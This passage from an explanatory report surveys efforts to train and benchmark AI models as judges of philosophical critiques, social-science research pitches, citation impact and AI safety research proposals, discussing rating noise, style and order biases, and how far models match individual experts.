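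These ceilings are probably too optimistic, because the final average includes Cooper's own final ratings and the other raters had spent hours discussing the critiques with her. Still, her first ratings clearly contain a lot of noise. This would make an emulator scored against them look worse than it is, and would make the ratings harder to learn from.

Discussion brought nearly all the large disagreements down to a difference of 0.3 or less. Many had arisen because raters read a text differently, or wanted different amounts of detail before they would count a position as refuted. Three disagreements stayed large:

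- Two raters found each other's interpretation of a text implausible.
- Raters differed over whether the author of a position must already have taken an objection into account. The position called for the state to enforce ethnic mixing in housing, and the critique said that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.
- Raters differed over an appeal to intuition. The position claimed that only interference by other people can make someone unfree, so that poverty does not reduce freedom. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose government had removed them at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree. Three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper gave it 0.35.

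An emulator of Cooper should rate the critique about legs at roughly 0.35, and an emulator of the group at roughly 0.63. The dataset's shared ratings include few cases like this, where a copy of one person differs from a copy of any competent judge.

### How close prompted models come

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave dozens of models a simple prompt with no example ratings and compared how they ranked the arguments with how Cooper did. GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error at 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The margins of error were about 0.017, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-4o, from 2024, had an error of 0.146. Two small models did no better than a random judge, whose error was 0.173. Newer and larger models generally did better, but turning on extended reasoning made little difference. The researchers suspected this was because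 companies train that mode mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

These scores are now history. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published a combined score from 0 to 100 on which random guessing gets 0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, give or take 2.1. The researchers estimate that the ceiling is about 91. The index has three parts with different weights:

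- LMCA (60%) measures how well a model's ratings match the human ones. By this time the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.
- ACCoRD (20%) measures whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent. For example, a model should not give "A and B" a higher probability than A.
- DTBench (20%) is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes their answers as objectively correct.

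Only the LMCA part of the index measures agreement with a human judge, so a model can raise its index score without agreeing more with Cooper. A model with perfect judgement would score only about 85 on LMCA because the human ratings are noisy, but it could score 100 on the other two parts. LMCA has 60% of the weight and the other parts have 20% each, so the estimated ceiling for the index is 91.

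The index uses a different measure of agreement from the 2025 study. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and everybody else contributed fewer than 700 of the dataset's 2,140 ratings, so for more than half of the critiques the average must be Cooper's rating alone.

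In August 2026, the best models were still well below the estimated ceiling on LMCA. The researchers loosely predicted that scores on LMCA would start to level off in about a year. On DTBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the questions correctly.

### Training a model on the ratings

The models in the index learned from Cooper only through their prompts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B, a medium-sized model whose weights anyone can download, on the expert ratings in LMCA. Cooper has rated nearly every critique in that dataset.

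The researchers first had to change how the model gives a rating. A judge model usually writes out its reasoning before giving a score, and researchers average several attempts because the score varies. This is slow and can fail. When *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to test another Qwen model, most of its responses hit the length limit before reaching a score. Reasoning also makes training harder, because the developer would need examples of good reasoning for each critique, and an expert takes much longer to write those than to give a number.

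The researchers instead asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. If the model puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, its rating is 7.1. This method gives the same rating every time. Skipping the reasoning raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. The error of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

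They then trained a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. A model's weights are stored in large matrices (tables of numbers). To each matrix it modifies, the adapter adds the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. The researchers used rank 16, which means that the thin matrix has 16 columns and the wide one has 16 rows. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, which has 16 million weights, the adapter has only 2 × 4,000 × 16 = 128,000. Training so few weights reduces the compute needed and makes it harder for the model to memorise a few hundred ratings.

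Training also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is and that training tries to reduce. If the loss were just the difference between the model's average and the expert's rating, it would ignore how the model spreads its probability over the ten digits. For example, if the expert's rating is 4.5, a model could match it perfectly by putting half of its probability on 0 and half on 9, which amounts to predicting that the critique is either worthless or excellent.

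The researchers avoided this by giving the model a target for all ten digits. If r is the expert's rating on the 0–9 scale, the target probability q_k of each digit k follows a bell curve centred on r:

q_k ∝ exp(−(k − r)² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the curve, and the ten values are scaled to add up to 1. If σ is 1 and r is 4.5, the target puts about 35% on each of 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, and less than 2% on each of 2 and 7. The loss is the *cross-entropy* between this target and the model's own probabilities p_k:

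loss = −Σ q_k log p_k

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so a model that splits its probability between 0 and 9 now gets a high loss. The curve also allows for the uncertainty in the expert's rating. If she gave a critique a 5, a model that leans towards 4 gets a much lower loss than one that leans towards 0.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained an adapter on each training set for three *epochs*, or passes through the data. The fourth training set had 343 critiques. Cooper's team takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so rating that many would take an expert at least 30 to 85 hours.

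On all five splits, the trained model had a lower ranking error on unseen critiques than the untrained one. Training closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Both Claude models reasoned in full, and the researchers averaged three attempts from each.

Three epochs were too few. The researchers repeated the fourth split with twelve epochs. They set aside a quarter of the training positions to check progress, which left 262 critiques to train on. The table shows the ranking error on the test critiques, in English and in a Mandarin translation.

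| Fourth split | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Training for twelve epochs roughly halved the English error, with fewer ratings than before. The small model's error of 0.053 is close to the 0.050 that Opus 4.8 scored in the earlier check, but the two figures probably come from different sets of critiques, so they don't show that the small model matched Opus 4.8.

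Longer training could also have taught the model the expert's inconsistencies. One measure of the Qwen model's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 after three epochs to a nearly perfect 0.98 after twelve. Its accuracy on unseen critiques still improved, so the harm from memorising some of the inconsistencies did not outweigh the benefit of longer training. This result comes from a single split of the data.

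### Whether the judge learned the argument or the style

Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model could order many pairs of critiques in LMCA correctly just by recognising who wrote them. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak. The long critiques the team wrote in its own distinctive style are almost always strong. The raters didn't see who wrote each critique, but they could often tell when a language model had written one.

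Most of the trained judge's gains came from this kind of critique. On one test split, the researchers looked at the critiques the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Critiques rated 0.1 or lower | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

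The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument, and training may have corrected this. If so, the model could have learned to mark down a style without learning anything about arguments. Another possible explanation is that the researchers generated many critiques with language models and kept some that the best AI judges had rated highly or disagreed about, so the bad model-written critiques were partly selected for being ones that AI judges overrate.

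To test the first explanation, the researchers had the trained judge rate rewritten versions of the critiques. Its ratings barely changed and it kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it had not simply memorised wording. The Mandarin results were less clear. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, although the longer training run suggests this was partly because training had stopped too early.

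The researchers acknowledge that rewriting the critiques doesn't remove every cue to who wrote them. A reworded critique can still be vague or raise five shallow objections. A stricter test would score the judge only on pairs in which a model wrote both critiques, because authorship then wouldn't help it choose between them.

### Whether the judge learned Cooper

A model that learned to assess arguments might still have learned nothing particular to Cooper. Opus 4.8 saw only instructions for scoring a critique and none of her ratings, but it matched her better than the Qwen model trained on several hundred of those ratings for three epochs. LMCA therefore probably measures mostly what any careful reasoner would see in an argument. That ability is useful in an assistant, but LMCA is a weak test of whether a model has copied one person's judgement. Similarly, Dawes's equal weights were a strong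 rival to a formula modelled on a particular judge.

The people who checked Cooper's ratings are also not a random sample of philosophers. She, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all work on the same project at Redwood Research. They wrote some of the critiques themselves, and one of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld. They tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but concede that their own intuitions influenced their ratings and that different raters might have produced different results. If they share errors, their ratings will agree more without being more accurate.

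One of their examples shows how the raters' shared background could matter. The position is that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique is that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and the embryo's only alternative was never to be born. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers know serious objections to it. The raters tried to balance the critique's initial appeal against those objections, and they didn't always agree on how much weight to give each. A group from another philosophical tradition might well weigh them quite differently.

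A developer could use the existing ratings to test whether a model can learn how Cooper's judgement differs from her colleagues'. They could train one adapter on Oesterheld's ratings and another on Cooper's ratings of the same critiques, then test both on new critiques that the two scored differently. If each adapter matched its own rater better than the other rater, it would have learned something about that person. By September 2025 Oesterheld had rated 211 critiques, close to the 262 in the twelve-epoch run, though a fair test would have to hold some out.

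## Learning a field's standards from publications and citations

Few experts will ever produce a record as large as Cooper's 1,400 ratings, but fields produce much larger ones all the time. Whenever a journal accepts a paper or an author cites one, someone has judged a piece of research, and anyone can look up the decision. A developer can train a model on these decisions without taking up an expert's time. The model then learns what the field as a whole rewards.

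Dawes's formulas predicted outcomes better when he fitted them to past outcomes than when he fitted them to a judge's ratings. Training on a field's publications and citations is closer to fitting outcomes, although these outcomes still consist of many people's opinions.

### Guessing a journal's rank from an idea

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use the term *institutional traces* for the record of what a field published and where. Individual reviewers are noisy, they argue, but over decades a field's journals still sort work into fairly consistent ranks. They regard the standards behind this sorting as collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which no single reviewer could write down. They tested whether a model could learn those standards in eight social sciences:

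1. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited.
2. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words. The pitch gave the research question, the theory and the claimed contribution, and left out the results, the authors and the journal.
3. The researchers fine-tuned three models per field (and a fourth in management) on thousands of pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that had published the article.
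4. They tested the models on new pitches from articles published after June 2025. Each tier supplied a quarter of them, so guessing would score 25%.

The researchers also meant to remove the methods, but the sample pitches they print still mention them. One describes an experiment comparing job applicants who listed video gaming on their CVs with applicants who listed volleyball.

| Field | Training pitches | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
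|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 35 percentage points on average and improved every model in every field. The fine-tuned column slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it shows whichever model did best on the test itself. In psychology, for example, the other two models scored 76.0% and 81.5%. Training all the models for the eight-field comparison took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a data-centre processor.

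In tests in spring 2026, leading general models did little better than chance. They tended to rate pitches too generously or put nearly all of them in the middle. Six of the 11 models tested on management never called a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2 by four points when both answered without reasoning first, but it still averaged only 32%.

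### Whether the editors had a fair test

In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, to rate the same pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier | Pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% | 120 |
| Majority vote of the editors | 41.6% | 89 |
| Majority vote of the junior researchers | 40.8% | 103 |
| Average editor alone | 36.2% | 8 each |
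| Average junior researcher alone | 31.7% | about 15 each |
| Average of 11 general models | 31.1% | 120 |

The majority votes cover fewer pitches because the researchers dropped ties, but this doesn't explain the gap. On the 89 pitches where the editors had a clear majority, averaging the probabilities of two fine-tuned models gave 62.9% accuracy. The pair was right and the editors' majority wrong on 32 of these pitches, and the reverse happened on 13.

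A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the editors and the model answered different questions. The survey asked the editors to rate the quality of each research idea, from "Top" down to "Fair", but the researchers marked each rating right or wrong according to where the article had appeared. An editor who gave a low rating to an idea they found dull was therefore marked wrong if a top journal had published it. The model, by contrast, had been trained on where articles appeared, which was what the researchers were scoring.

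The model had also trained on 4,479 examples of where one tier ends and the next begins. The editors seem to have agreed roughly on which pitches were better but not on where to draw the lines between tiers. Their agreement on the exact tier was close to chance (0.047 on a version of Cohen's kappa for many raters), but they scored 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

The researchers also showed models two management pitches at a time and asked which was better, so the models didn't need to know where each tier begins. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picked the pitch from the higher tier in 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 76.0% for the same model before fine-tuning and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Fine-tuning added about eight points on this test, whereas the smaller management models gained at least 32 points on the four-tier test. Much of what the models learned from fine-tuning was therefore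 probably where the boundaries between tiers lie. The editors did not take this version of the test, so we don't know how they would have compared.

The editors also gave only about three ratings per pitch, too few to average out much of the noise, and the median editor spent about 15 minutes on all eight pitches. But the junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch and did no better. In simulated junior panels as small as the editors' panels, accuracy fell to 36.1%, so the extra ratings added about five points. More editors might therefore have narrowed the 18-point gap but probably wouldn't have closed it. Dropping the ten editors who averaged less than a minute per pitch didn't help either.

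Gong and colleagues accept that a journal's tier is only a proxy for quality. A good idea may end up in a minor journal because the authors carried it out badly or drew an unsympathetic reviewer, and a pitch shows neither, so nobody could score 100%. They argue that this noise affects every judge equally, so comparisons between judges remain valid. That is fair for noise, but it doesn't cover patterns in the labels unrelated to an idea's quality, because the model had thousands of chances to learn them and the editors were not looking for them.

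### Sorting by confidence

A fine-tuned model gives each of the four tiers a probability, and the researchers treated the highest as the model's confidence. In all 24 combinations of model and field, average confidence was higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The editors rated their own confidence on a five-point scale, averaging 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

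This makes a model that is right only 59% of the time more useful, because a journal could act on its confident predictions and send the rest to people. Across all fields and models, the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time, with political science lowest at 81.7%. But a tenth is only 20 pitches in most fields and 12 in management. Accuracy in management fell to between 73% and 80% for the most confident quarter, and to 70% or less for the most confident half.

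The order of the predictions is more reliable than the probabilities themselves. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the pitches where it is 80% confident. The most accurate management model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, while the gap for another model, GPT-4.1-nano, was about 10. An editor who wanted to fast-track every pitch above 90% confidence would need to check how often that particular model is right on such pitches.

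Gong and colleagues recommend their models for this kind of sorting, not as a replacement for peer review. They also report that the four management models were right on all 14 top-tier pitches on which they agreed. But the models also agreed on 12 second-tier pitches and got six of those wrong, so their agreement is less reliable than the top-tier result suggests.

### Labels against step-by-step reasoning

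The researchers also tried training models to reason about each pitch before choosing a tier. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer scored 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from the final label.

This approach reached 40.3% in management, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the four models trained only to output the label. Reasoning didn't help general models either. GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without it. The researchers think models learn to recognise good ideas better from examples than from explanations. That would fit the earlier finding that experts' stated criteria didn't help a model match their scores.

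The comparison covers only one reinforcement learning method in one field, and the models trained that way were partly different from those that learned from labels. At about the same time, another team trained models with written reasoning on a different record, a field's citations, and got large improvements.

### Learning from citations

Citations are a more common target than journal tiers. According to *MIRAI* (2026), the first models to predict them used information such as a paper's authors and venue, while some recent ones use only the title and abstract. Gong and colleagues consider citations a poor guide to what an evaluator does, because citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' contacts, and aren't available to a reviewer deciding on a paper.

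The largest attempt is by Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They took 2.1 million preprints published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time. They kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, mostly in physics. A model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and predicted which paper had more citations. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions.

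Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers tested each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. This rule penalises that bias heavily, and one small untrained model scored 5.3%, far below random guessing. The table shows results for the largest of their newer models before and after training.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
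|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers like those in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The gains carried over to later papers and to other measures of success, and partly to other fields. A version trained only on computer science still improved by about three points in mathematics and six in physics. The conference result needs careful interpretation because the researchers compared only papers from the top and bottom tenths by review score, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The review scores in a typical pair differed by about six points on a ten-point scale.

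GPT-5.4, a general model, did nearly as well without this training. It scored 81.6% on the main test, 1.1 percentage points below Scientific Judge, and beat it in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). In the pairwise test in management, models without such training also ranked papers fairly well.

The main test was easier than most real choices, because the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and the better one had at least twice as many as the other. Models did much worse on *TastyBench*, a harder benchmark from 2025. It ranked 38 papers on one narrow topic, the use of reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the papers in pairs using summaries of their core ideas without the results. Their rankings were not much better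 than chance. The benchmark's creators concluded that these models did not have superhuman research taste, but suspected that citations were a flawed measure of it.

Seeing the results may have affected Scientific Judge's performance as much as the difficulty of the pairs did. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the model could tell whether an idea had worked, whereas research taste means judging an idea before that is known. In *TastyBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did considerably better when it read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results. Its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. The journal pitches are closer to what a funder sees, since they leave the results out.

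### An idea generator trained against the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Scientific Thinker takes the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and generates several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Training used 4,000 papers.

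The researchers compared ideas from the trained and untrained versions of the idea generator. The trained version won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers published after the training period. Most of this gain didn't depend on what Scientific Judge had learned from citations. When they repeated the training with an ordinary small model as the judge, the trained version still won 73.0% of the time.

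Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged all of these contests, with no human judges. They voted on which idea would collect more citations, the same question the judge had answered during training. The researchers defend the vote by noting that it picked the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time, but those pairs had large gaps in citations. Here the voters compared two untested ideas from language models, one of which had been trained to win this kind of contest. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas, so the vote may not reflect their real value.

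Scientific Thinker also competed against the three voting models. It won 54.2% of these contests on average, up from 30.3% before training, beating GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but losing to Gemini 3 Pro. In each contest, one of the three voters was judging its own idea, which may have counted against Scientific Thinker.

A model can have a high win rate and still produce ideas with little variety. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that language models' ideas cluster around particular patterns and are less diverse than those in human papers. Rewarding a model for ideas that look highly citable could make this worse, and Tong and colleagues leave recognising distinctive ideas to future work.

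### Quality, topic, fashion or prestige

A model could predict a paper's journal or citations without assessing the idea. In some fields the subject alone may be enough, and psychology, which had the highest accuracy, is the clearest case. Its "strong" tier contains only four journals, including the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*. The "fair" tier includes specialist journals on ageing and happiness, and the "limited" tier includes one on religion and spirituality. A model that only recognised these subjects would place many pitches correctly. Gong and colleagues instead attribute the high accuracy to psychology's standardised way of writing up research, but they did not measure how standardised each field is.

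Economics shows a similar pattern. When the best model rated an economics pitch "fair", it was right 97% of the time. The "fair" tier includes journals of economic history, health economics and population economics. But the model recognised only 46% of the pitches from the five most prestigious journals, which cover the whole discipline, and put most of the rest in the tier below. The top two tiers may also be closer in quality.

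The researchers' fine-tuned models may rely on surface cues such as a pitch's topic. The researchers reject this because untrained models scored near chance on the same pitches, but an untrained model could recognise environmental psychology without knowing that the researchers put that subject's journal in the second tier. They also found that general models could use such cues when a prompt named lists of journals. The models listed journals in their reasoning and matched the pitch to one by topic and style. The researchers left this prompt out of their main comparison because it let models identify the journal, but a fine-tuned model could learn the same shortcut from its examples.

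The four management models averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% in the other seven fields, about the same as general models that had no such training. This shows that most of what they learned was specific to management, not a general ability to recognise good ideas. It doesn't prove that they learned only topics, because standards may differ between fields.

Citations also reflect how popular a topic is. In one example from Tong and colleagues, Scientific Judge compares two papers' dates, topics, practical relevance and citation momentum, and picks an optimisation method on the grounds that such methods stay useful for longer. That is a sensible way to forecast attention, but none of the headings in its reasoning is about whether the paper's claims are right. Topic can't explain everything the model learned, though, because training also improved accuracy on 245 pairs that the researchers had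 matched for closely similar content, and on another 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist had written both papers. The gains on the two tests were between 8 and 12 points.

The second of those tests was meant to rule out prestige, which is a real danger for AI reviewers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that showing language models the authors' identities reduced their recommendations to reject by about 25% for identical manuscripts, and that prestigious institutions benefited most. Neither Scientific Judge nor the journal models were given author names, but the labels can still favour famous groups if their papers get into better journals and attract more citations than equally good work from elsewhere. A model might then learn those groups' preferred subjects and writing style. The journal study has no test comparing papers by the same author.

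A field's preferences also change over time. Gong and colleagues trained one management model on articles from 2015 to 2020, and it scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches. The same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The version trained on older articles rated about 50% too many pitches "exceptional", which the researchers attribute to rising standards as competition for space in top journals increased. A change in the topics those journals publish could have had a similar effect.

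What a model learns depends on which measure of a paper's success it is trained to predict. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) reports scores for 998 quantum physics papers on seven dimensions, including citations and the standing of the journal. In a statistical model, the other six scores explained about 74% of the variation in citations. For journal standing, the other six scores, which included citations, explained only 17%. A model that had learned to predict one of these would often be wrong about the other. *SciImpact* (2026) treats impact as seven separate targets, including citations, awards, patents and media coverage.

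### From a field to one person

A model that perfectly captured a field's standards would still reproduce most individual experts' judgements poorly. The average management editor chose the journal's actual tier for 36.2% of pitches, so a model that always gave the actual tier would match that editor's ratings at the same rate. The mismatches reflect the editor's own taste, noise and a different use of the scale. The study can't separate these causes because each editor rated only eight pitches, once each.

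A model of the field is still a useful baseline for an AI trained to copy one expert. It is stricter than a prompt describing a generic expert, because it has learned what the community rewards. If the AI matches the expert's judgements no better than the field model does, it has probably learned nothing particular to her.

A model trained on the field's record could also be a starting point for emulating one expert. The smallest training set in the journal study had 2,094 pitches, which would take an expert about 350 hours to label at ten minutes each. A developer could instead fine-tune the field's model on a few hundred of the expert's own verdicts, which would only have to teach it where she differs from her colleagues. The developer could find those differences quickly by asking her about the pitches on which the model is most confident, since each disagreement there would reveal something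 unusual about her judgement. Neither study tried this. The obvious risk is that wherever she has given no verdict, the emulator would probably present the field's opinion as hers.

The approach also needs a field with a long record of publications and citations. Gong and colleagues tested it only in the social sciences, where journal rankings have had decades to become established. Alignment research is much younger and has no comparable journal hierarchy, and many of its papers have had little time to gather citations. An emulator for this field would have to rely more on ratings collected from experts for that purpose.

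## Testing models on AI safety research proposals

Alignment research has no long record of journal decisions to learn from, so Baig and colleagues paid researchers to judge proposals. Their benchmark *TASTE*, released in August 2026, tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred, a choice similar to the one in the opening case.

### Writing and judging the proposals

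The team started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which runs four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read each one and wrote questions that might have led someone to propose it. The team added its own questions and kept 45 in total. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of 200 to 300 words each. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones.

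Consider an invented example from *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Suppose the question is how a company can tell whether its reviewers' approval is evidence that an AI's answers are right when the reviewers can't check the answers themselves. In the first proposal, two copies of a model debate specialist questions in front of laypeople, and researchers measure whether the debate helps the laypeople pick the right answer. In the second, researchers give the more persuasive debater the wrong side to find the kinds of question on which debate misleads people. The first proposal answers the question more directly, but it closely resembles published experiments.

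Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the real proposals, four of them to each question:

1. Each researcher read the three proposals alone, scored them from 1 to 5, wrote comments and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They had 90 minutes for five questions.
2. The four split into pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements, with an hour for five questions.
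3. Each researcher then gave revised scores.

This comes to about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A score of 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher, a 3 meant one at the level of a research fellow, and a 1 meant typical language model output. Nearly half of the 1,071 overall scores were 1s or 2s, and only 20 were 5s. The researchers had instructions to judge the idea itself and not how well it answered the question, so the second debate proposal could easily win.

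### From noisy scores to 92 pairs

Before discussion, when two researchers each preferred one of two proposals for the same question, they chose the same one only 53% of the time. Discussion didn't raise this rate, which was 49% afterwards, but it made researchers' confidence a better predictor of agreement. Baig and colleagues checked this by comparing each researcher's verdicts with those of the two people who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Verdicts given with strong confidence matched 59% of the time before discussion and 68% after it. Those given with weak or medium confidence matched less than half the time after discussion.

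The discussions probably did more than average out two people's errors, because averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%. But the 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

The team built the benchmark from pairs of proposals. A pair qualified if one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. These criteria gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

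Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do on the benchmark. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took each proposal's score from someone in the other discussion pair and checked whether the preferred proposal still scored higher. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% depends on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten, since choosing those pairs at random gave figures between 70% and 82%. As the earlier calculation showed, an emulator could score above the rate at which people agree.

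These figures are for clear cases, which the team selected from a set where agreement was otherwise close to chance, but a funder also has to decide the unclear cases.

Most of the verdicts also come from two researchers on the panel. One supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs and the other for 27, so a model's score depends mostly on how well it predicts those two people.

### Why the researchers disagreed

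The team recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
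| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge. More time or clearer writing would remove many of these. The two most common causes account for 44% and are closer to what people mean by taste. For example, two researchers might disagree about whether debate still helps once the debaters know far more than their audience. Rereading the proposal wouldn't settle that, and an emulator of either researcher would have to learn that researcher's view.

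In one recorded discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Each model read the researchers' rubric and two proposals, then gave the probability that the researcher had scored the first one higher. The team averaged the answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original questions in the prompt.

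Scores ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%. General ability predicted scores poorly. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index that month, scored 51%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%.

Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. In a harder version of the test, where it rated each proposal alone, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both versions.

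With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. The standard error of a score p on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for Fable 5 gives

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051.

The 95% margin is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of tests. All 19 models scored in or very near that range, with Fable 5 the highest at 60%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable 5's accuracy rose steadily with more reasoning, which is some evidence that its score wasn't luck.

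The real margin of error is wider than ten points because the pairs aren't independent. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them may get as many as ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for researchers fell to about 70%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 8, well within the margin of error for so few pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, fell from 56% on the full benchmark to 40%. Measuring a model's accuracy to within five points would take about 370 independent pairs.

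### Order, the question and novelty

Many models changed their answer when the team swapped the order of the two proposals. Qwen3.7-Max was the most affected. Its probability changed by an average of 25 percentage points when the order was swapped, though it also changed by 16 points when the model answered the same question twice in the same order. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the team averaged over both orders, which a user who asks only once can't do.

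The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions in the rubric to ignore this. The effect was clearest in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. When they could see the question, 16 of the 19 models scored below chance on these pairs. Fable 5 scored 31% on them and 69% on the other 74 pairs. Another model read the written justifications and judged that 42% of those for same-question pairs rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs.

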